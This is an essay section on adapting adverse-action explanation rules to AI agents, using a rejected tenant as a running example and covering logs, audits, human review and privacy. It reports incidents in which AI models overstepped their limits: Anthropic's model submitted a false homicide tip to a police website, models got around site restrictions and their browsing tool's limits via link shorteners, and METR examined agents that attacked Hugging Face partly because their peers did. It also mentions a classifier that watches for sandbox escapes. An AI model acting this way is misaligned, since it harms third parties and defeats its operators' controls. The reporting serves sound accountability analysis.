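### Naming the agent that dropped someone

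A lender that evaluates applicants in stages must give reasons from the stage the applicant failed. Similarly, when a chain of agents evaluates someone, the notice should identify the agent that rejected the person and the company that was running it.

This requires a record of every handoff. In Darapaneni and colleagues' version, each entry lists the sending and receiving agents, the permissions one requested for the other, the permissions granted, and the origin of the instruction. For the letting platform that held a request for seven hours, the entries would also need to show when each message left and arrived. A reader could then see that the request left at 10:00 and reached Ms Brandt's agent at 17:00.

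Common protocols for connecting agents don't supply all of this information. Darapaneni and colleagues examined the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. Neither includes a label showing where an instruction came from or passes on the limits set by the original user. Companies have to add this information themselves, and it will be of little use across a chain of agents unless they agree on a format.

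*Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Sundar, 2026) proposes that agents explain what they did, how uncertain they were and how they coordinated with other agents, and that users choose when to see each explanation. These explanations would help the property manager notice the platform's delay. Ms Brandt isn't the agent's user, so she would depend on the property manager to pass them on. The standard also assumes that one agent in the chain dropped her, but in the platform example the agent that closed her file was reacting to a delay somewhere else.

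### Hard rules and guesses

For agents, the duty to disclose any fact that caused an automatic refusal should cover cut-offs that the agent invents as well as those in its instructions. The minimum score of 600 is easy to find because the property manager wrote it down. The 24-hour deadline appears only in an email and a change of status, so the manager would have to search the log for conditions that the agent applied to people. She may find that it enforced the deadline against Ms Brandt and waived it for someone else. The notice should then make clear that the agent made exceptions, because calling the deadline automatic would be misleading.

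Colorado's proposed rule on disclosing inferences may matter more for agents than for scoring models, because an agent that reads an enquiry can infer the sender's sex, age or family circumstances without being asked.

Darapaneni and colleagues show how an audit could detect such guesses. They simulated a loan-servicing agent that inferred customers' sex from their names. It guessed wrong for 902 of 6,000 accounts, and 314 of those received an adverse action. Among customers with similar risk, the adverse-action rate was 6 percentage points higher for those the agent took to be women than for those it took to be men. They built this bias into the simulation, so the result shows that the audit can detect it but not whether real agents behave this way.

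The audit relied on guesses that the agent wrote down in its reasoning. If an agent acted on a guess without recording it, the company would have no inference to disclose. The company could still compare how the agent treated men and women if it knew each person's gender, but a lender or landlord often has good reasons not to collect that information.

### What the missing information would have changed

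Having an agent give the deadline warning that Regulation B requires of lenders would cost a company almost nothing, and the agent could also send a reminder. If the agent still turned someone down, Colorado's draft would require the company to list what was missing.

A notice about an agent's decision should also state what difference the missing information would have made, because an agent may ask for information that doesn't affect its decision. The property manager can test a claim such as "If we had received your pay slips by Tuesday morning, we would have continued to consider you" by rerunning the task with the pay slips already in the inbox. If the agent still drops Ms Brandt, the missing pay slips were not the reason.

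The notice must also distinguish between documents that someone didn't send and documents that the agent didn't open. "Proof of income not provided" would wrongly imply that Ms Brandt was at fault, because the company had the file. To tell the two cases apart, the company needs records of what arrived and what the agent read.

Even a well-tested statement covers only the next step, not whether she would have got the flat.

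### Who already asks for these records

All of these standards depend on someone keeping records. Colorado's record-keeping duty doesn't specify what an agent's record should contain. The European Union, Singapore and the US government have each partly specified this, but have left a good deal optional.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that people can trace how they operated. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use those systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Darapaneni and colleagues present their own record as the form an Article 12 log should take for an agent, but Article 12 doesn't specify entries for instructions, sources and permissions, and the Act doesn't define an agent. The logging duties have been postponed until December 2027, and they would not cover the letting agent, because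 its use is not on the high-risk list.

Singapore launched a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026, according to the digital ministry MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework's recommendations, as summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), include logging an agent's planning and reasoning so that people can verify it, giving its tools as little access as possible, defining checkpoints that need human approval, and auditing regularly. An update in May added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems and third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

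A company that followed this advice would have much of what it needed to explain a refusal. But the framework is a best-practice guide, as the law firm CMS notes in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, so a rejected tenant cannot enforce it against a landlord who ignores it. The reasoning in the log may also differ from what led the agent to its decision.

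The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how agents could log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to link each action to a person who had authorised it. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The agency is still inviting comments, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, shows. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US government's new name for AI.)

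The project will start with agents that organisations run themselves and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. That might exclude the personal agent that delayed Ms Brandt's pay slips. NIST is also preparing security controls for single agents and groups of agents, to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. These controls could help protect a log from tampering without requiring anyone to explain what is in it.

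NIST's work does address a problem that could make an otherwise complete log useless. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the project's staff, warns that people often share their own passwords with agents. If the property manager's agent used her account, the log might show that she, rather than the agent, had marked Ms Brandt's file inactive. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system operating it.

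### Correction and a reviewer who can reverse the action

Colorado's rights to correction and human review would both need adapting for agents. A correction has to reach every place where the agent stored the mistake. The letting agent might have saved a note that Ms Brandt was slow to reply. If the property manager reopens the file but leaves the note, the agent could use it against her when she applies for another flat.

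Darapaneni and colleagues therefore want each item in an agent's memory to carry its source and date, so that a company can find everything that came from a particular document or guess. They acknowledge that if a company has used someone's data to train a model, deleting the original record does not remove the data from the model.

A right to review helps little if the agent has already done something irreversible. By the time Ms Brandt hears from the property manager, another tenant has the flat, so it is too late to suspend the outcome during a review, as the Colorado draft would otherwise require. Before letting the flat, perhaps a day before, the company would have to tell applicants that it had dropped them and give a person the power to reopen their files. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that whether an action is reversible depends on its effects. For example, recalling an email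 may not undo its effects, because someone may already have read it.

They propose sending irreversible actions to a person for approval. They tested a sample policy on 84 combinations of action, value and source of instruction. It let the agent proceed alone in 7, sent 42 to a person and blocked 35. That is a lot of approvals, and NIST warns in its blog post that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. A property manager who approved each closed file without thinking would satisfy a rule on human involvement but still miss the unread pay slips.

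The reviewer's attention would be better reserved for people who object and a random sample of those who don't. Darapaneni and colleagues also suggest having reviewers form their own view before they see the system's recommendation, and checking some of the cases where they agreed with it. In Ms Brandt's case, the reviewer would read her pay slips before the agent's note that she had missed a deadline. The evidence of a genuine review would be a record of what the reviewer opened, what she concluded and whether she had ever overruled the agent.

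### Would the records cost too much?

A small landlord could reasonably object that nobody keeps this many records to let a flat. He would need to store logs, the model version and copies of everything the agent read, then pay for replays and for someone to interpret them.

Most of this expense comes from replays and stored documents, and few cases need either. The basic entries are small. Darapaneni and colleagues' sample entry for a handoff is under forty lines, and software writes it automatically. The company could keep basic entries for every applicant, keep the full materials only for people it turned down, and run replays only for complaints and a random sample. The sample matters because someone who receives a false but plausible reason is unlikely to complain. The vendor that supplies the small landlord's agent could build in the record-keeping and spread the cost over thousands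 of customers.

Companies also have their own reasons to create some of these records, because the checks that block an agent's excessive request for authority also record where the request came from. Darapaneni and colleagues calculated the effect of such checks, assuming an 8% chance at each handoff that one agent requests more authority for the next than it is entitled to pass on. Without checks, 49% of tasks with eight handoffs would end in an action outside the original authority. Checks that caught 95% of these requests at each handoff would reduce that to about 3%. The 8% and 95% figures are assumptions, not measurements.

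The privacy objection is more serious. To explain one refusal, the company would keep pay slips, messages and perhaps social media profiles for forty people, most of whom have no further dealings with it. Hackers could steal this material, and the company might be tempted to use it for something else. European law also limits organisations to the personal data they need.

Darapaneni and colleagues would keep the structure of the record for the full legal period but delete most of the content much sooner. The company would replace a document with a hash, a short code calculated from the document's contents. If Ms Brandt later produced her pay slips, the company could recalculate the code and confirm that they were the same files. The company would also restrict who can read the records and log everyone who does.

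The structure alone is enough for some important checks. For example, the property manager can find out whether the agent gave Ms Brandt less time than other people by comparing the times of its requests and deadlines, without seeing anyone's pay slips. But a hash cannot replace a document in a replay. If the agent relied on a web page that has since changed, the property manager can use the hash to tell that the page is different, but not to recover what it used to contain.

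The company must therefore keep the content itself for people it turned down, at least until their deadline to complain has passed. This puts the greatest privacy burden on people who have already lost the flat. It seems a fair exchange if they can see what the company holds and have it deleted early, because a company that gave a false reason would be much harder to catch without those documents.

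## Which standards would fail for agents, and why?

Some of the rules for credit notices would work badly for agents even if companies kept perfect records. A redesigned notice could fix several of these problems, but others would arise with any letter that explains one decision to one person.

### A list of factors leaves out the search

A short list of factors can fairly summarize a credit score because every applicant's score depends on the same inputs. An agent, however, chooses what to examine as it works, and that choice can affect the outcome more than anything it finds.

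Suppose a letting agent handles applications from 50 women and 50 men. Ten of the women and ten of the men have an old court judgment for debt. The agent searches court records for 40 of the women but only five of the men, and rejects everyone whose judgment it finds. If the people it searched are typical, it finds eight of the women's judgments and one of the men's. All nine can receive a notice that accurately gives the reason as "court judgment for debt", but the women will not learn that nine of the ten men with judgments passed.

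Listing more than four factors would not help, because the agent's decision to search is not a fact about the applicant. The company could make the agent check the same sources for everyone, as a lender does. Or it could add a line to the notice: "We searched court records about you, but not about most other applicants." There is good reason to require that line, since few companies would want to include it.

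### There may be no average applicant

Regulation B's comparisons with average applicants work because lenders score many applicants on the same scorecard. An agent may do a task only once, and may treat each person differently while doing it.

Suppose an events company asks an agent to hire a caterer for a wedding. The agent negotiates with six caterers and drops one who took two days to answer a question about nut allergies. It didn't ask the others that question, so there is no average response time to compare with hers. The company could rerun the task a hundred times to create a comparison group, but software would have to invent the caterer's replies, which are what the company wants to judge.

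A comparison with the winner would be more useful. The company could write, "The caterer we hired confirmed within an hour that her kitchen was nut-free." That would reveal a little about a competitor, and also expose unequal treatment if the agent had asked the winner an easier question. For work that an agent does thousands of times, such as screening tenants, the company could instead standardise the questions and calculate real averages. The agent would behave more like a scorecard, and the company would lose some of the flexibility it bought the agent for.

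### Naming a factor without explaining its effect

Adverse-action standards allow a lender to name a factor without explaining its effect. This omission does limited damage when the lender knows the formula, but the party instructing an agent may know nothing about the agent's reasons beyond what is in the notice.

Suppose a charity's agent withholds a payment to a supplier and gives "invoice amount" as the reason. The invoice might have exceeded the charity's spending limit, in which case the agent did its job. Or the agent might have read euros as dollars, in which case the treasurer should stop it from handling any payments until someone fixes the problem. The treasurer can't tell whether to stop the agent without knowing how the amount led to its decision.

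A redesigned rule could fix much of this by requiring the company to state the direction of each factor and the limit or comparison the agent applied. Replaying the agent's decisions could often test the company's answer. It is harder to establish why the agent treats a fact as it does, and even harder to judge whether it should treat the fact that way.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people can't follow its rules, and nonintuitive if they can follow the rules but can't tell whether the rules make sense. The paper argues that US credit law and the GDPR deal almost entirely with inscrutability and leave people to judge the rules by intuition. Intuition catches obviously bad rules, but machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed.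 If replays showed that the charity's agent treated invoices as less trustworthy when they arrived at night, the treasurer would understand the rule but still not know whether it was a sensible sign of fraud.

Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Such documentation would help less with an agent that makes up a rule during a task, because no developer considered that rule. The charity could at least document why it let the agent handle payments and which tests the agent had passed first.

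### Safe wording invites boilerplate

Lenders that use the CFPB's sample forms get legal protection. This saves small lenders the cost of a lawyer, but it also makes a phrase on the official list safer to use than one the lender writes itself.

The temptation would be greater with agents. A lender using a scorecard starts with a calculation that points to certain boxes. A language model can write a fluent justification for any box, so a company that accepted only approved phrases could get one for every refusal, whatever had happened. "Did not respond in time" would fit both Ruth Brandt and someone whose message the agent had failed to open.

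Regulators could keep sample forms without guaranteeing that using their wording complies with the law. A form could have blanks for the step at which someone was eliminated, the rule the agent applied and who chose the rule. Legal protection could then depend on whether the company had checked a sample of its notices against its records.

### Thirty days is too late

Ms Brandt lost the flat within two days, so a letter that met Colorado's 30-day deadline could come weeks too late. Other actions cause harm even faster, such as paying the wrong account or publishing a private document.

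This is a reason to give notice before the agent acts, as New York had to do before stopping someone's welfare payments. A warning also avoids some of the difficulty of reconstructing reasons afterwards. If the agent writes, "We will close your application unless your pay slips arrive by Thursday," the company has committed itself to a rule, and ordinary software can check whether the agent followed it.

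Delay can also do harm, though. Suppose a payment company's agent closes 200 accounts a month, four of them by mistake, and the company starts giving three days' notice. If half of the four customers object in time, the company avoids two mistakes and delays 196 justified closures. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the accounts are merely dormant, but three days gives fraudsters plenty of time to move the money.

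The company could ask a person to approve each action instead, but approval mainly protects whoever instructs the agent. Only Ms Brandt knows that she sent her pay slips, so the warning needs to go to her.

A third option is to block dangerous actions automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which watches for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works without anyone knowing the model's reasons, but only for kinds of action that someone has anticipated.

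### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had instructed its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a murder listed there, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

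Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on October 7 about a false homicide tip that its model had submitted to their unsolved murder website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The model had sent the tip 81 days earlier. The police then found it in the site's records, where it had been listed as spam and never forwarded to them. They complained that Anthropic had not informed them for months, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026).

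An adverse-action notice would have had no recipient, because nobody had applied for anything and Anthropic had not made a decision about anyone. Police action on the tip could have hurt the victim's family or an innocent suspect, but Anthropic had no dealings with either.

The explanation would have been easy to write: "Our model submitted this form while carrying out practice tasks on random websites." This is specific and, as far as anyone knows, true. But the police needed to know which tip to discard and whether the model had sent others, and this explanation would have told them neither.

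The deadline would fail too. Anthropic could not report the tip until it knew about it, and companies can take a long time to find out what their agents have done. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed a break-in from January 2026, which the company found only in August. A 30-day deadline starting at the break-in would have expired about six months earlier. If the deadline started at discovery instead, a company could postpone it by not looking for incidents.

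The rules on data breaches are a better model. Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours after it learns of a breach to tell the regulator, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A similar rule for agents would need a separate duty to search the logs, so that a company could not avoid reporting problems by not looking for them.

Letters about single incidents can also hide what the incidents have in common. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that a site had restricted to people with a token or a paid account, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in the model's browsing tool. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as instructed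 works around the restriction instead of stopping. Each website owner could see only one incident. The owners still needed private notices with the details, though, because Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its public report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Solving these problems requires a duty to report incidents, which starts from what the agent did rather than from someone's application. A better-written adverse-action notice would not solve them.

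### Harm from many agents at once

Suppose a clinic's booking site can handle 400 requests a minute, and 500 patients each have an agent that checks it once a minute for cancelled appointments. The site stops responding, and a man without an agent can't book.

Each agent has a true and innocent reason: its user wanted an earlier appointment. If any one agent were removed, the site would still fail with the other 499, so none of them passes the test the Supreme Court applied to credit reports in *Safeco*. Shapley values would correctly assign each agent one five-hundredth of the blame, but 500 letters explaining this would be of no use to the man.

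Agents also sometimes influence each other. In METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's stated reason for continuing was partly that its peers were doing the same. An explanation of that agent's conduct therefore depends partly on why the other agents continued, and their reasons may include what the first agent did.

The clinic is the only party that sees all the requests, so it could explain the failure to the man. It could also prevent another failure by limiting each agent to one check an hour, which would cut traffic to about eight requests a minute. It wouldn't need to know any agent's reasons to set that limit.

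### Would audits and limits on action do more?

Some scholars think individual explanations are the wrong remedy well beyond these cases. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warn of a "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, and those who have them may still be unable to change anything. The right to an explanation also belongs to individuals, while the harm often comes from how a system classifies a group.

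People may not want an explanation. Edwards and Veale cite Mario Costeja González, who went to court because a Google search for his name led to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid. He wanted the link removed and apparently had no interest in why Google ranked it so highly. In their statement, the Philadelphia police likewise asked technology companies to prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement, not to explain why it had happened.

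Edwards and Veale would put more effort into building better systems and letting regulators and civil society groups review whole systems for accuracy and bias. Their follow-up article, Edwards and Veale (2018), *Enslaving the Algorithm*, asks in its title whether a "right to better decisions" should replace the right to an explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, also recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, prefer models that people can interpret directly, even if they are somewhat less accurate. This is harder to do for agents, because no simple model can read and answer a landlord's email.

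Audits are better than letters to applicants at detecting some problems. An auditor who compared the agent's searches of court records would see that it had searched for 40 women and five men, which the nine rejected applicants could not learn from their letters.

An explanation to the person affected can reveal rare mistakes that an audit would probably miss. Suppose an agent fails to open the pay slips in one of every 200 files. An auditor who reads 50 files at random has a 78% chance of seeing no such mistake. If this happened to Ms Brandt, she would recognise the mistake as soon as she read in the explanation that her pay slips had not arrived.

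An audit also requires an auditor with access. When Edwards and Veale's article appeared, a review on the legal site Jotwell pointed out that the United States had no federal agency for algorithms. Even members of Congress can struggle to get records. In August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for the logs of its cybersecurity incidents and asked how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year. Casar (2026) complained in September that the company had not released the logs or addressed that question.

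Limits on what an agent can do don't depend on an auditor or an attentive recipient. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after finding the false tip and the other incidents. Without web access, the model could not have submitted the tip. The classifier meant to detect escapes might have missed it, because the model was supposed to be on the web. But a company can't impose so broad a limit on an agent that needs the web to do its job, such as a letting agent that has to submit forms and send email.

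The best defence of individual explanations is that some people are owed them. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put one's interests to those in power, plan around the rules and contest mistakes. This interest is especially strong when an institution has power over people and they can't realistically avoid it. She accepts that an explanation is a right only if it protects this interest better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden, so the dispute is partly about evidence.

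Vredenburgh's argument seems to cover Ms Brandt, who needs somewhere to live, better than the caterer, who can look for another wedding. Vredenburgh also wants more than today's notices provide. She wants explanations of the rules and of how they affect the population as a whole, with free experts to help people use them. The experts would directly address Edwards and Veale's point about time and expertise.

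Agents complicate her proposal, because an agent that allows one applicant 24 hours and another three days may not be following any rule, which would leave applicants with nothing to plan around. When the stakes are high, the company should therefore give the agent a rule and publish it, instead of reconstructing a reason for each refusal.

Seth Lazar argues that the public, as well as the person affected, must be able to know how those in power govern them and to challenge it, according to his research group MINT's summary, *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. Private letters can't give the public that ability, but published rules and audit results could.

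Margot Kaminski, a law professor, argued in *Binary Governance* (2019) for combining audits with justifications to individuals. Audits can improve a system on average, but they do not treat a person as someone entitled to a justification. She also thought that cooperation between companies and regulators would fail unless outsiders could hold both to account.

Selbst and Barocas consider individual explanations necessary but insufficient, which is close to her position, although they are often cited against such explanations. Their view is also the most convincing one for agents that screen people for homes, jobs or loans, because auditors can use the letters to decide where to look. If an agent drops 20,000 applicants a year and overlooks the pay slips of one in 200, about a hundred people have evidence of a fault that a small random audit would probably miss. They can report it only if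 the company tells them truthfully why it dropped them.
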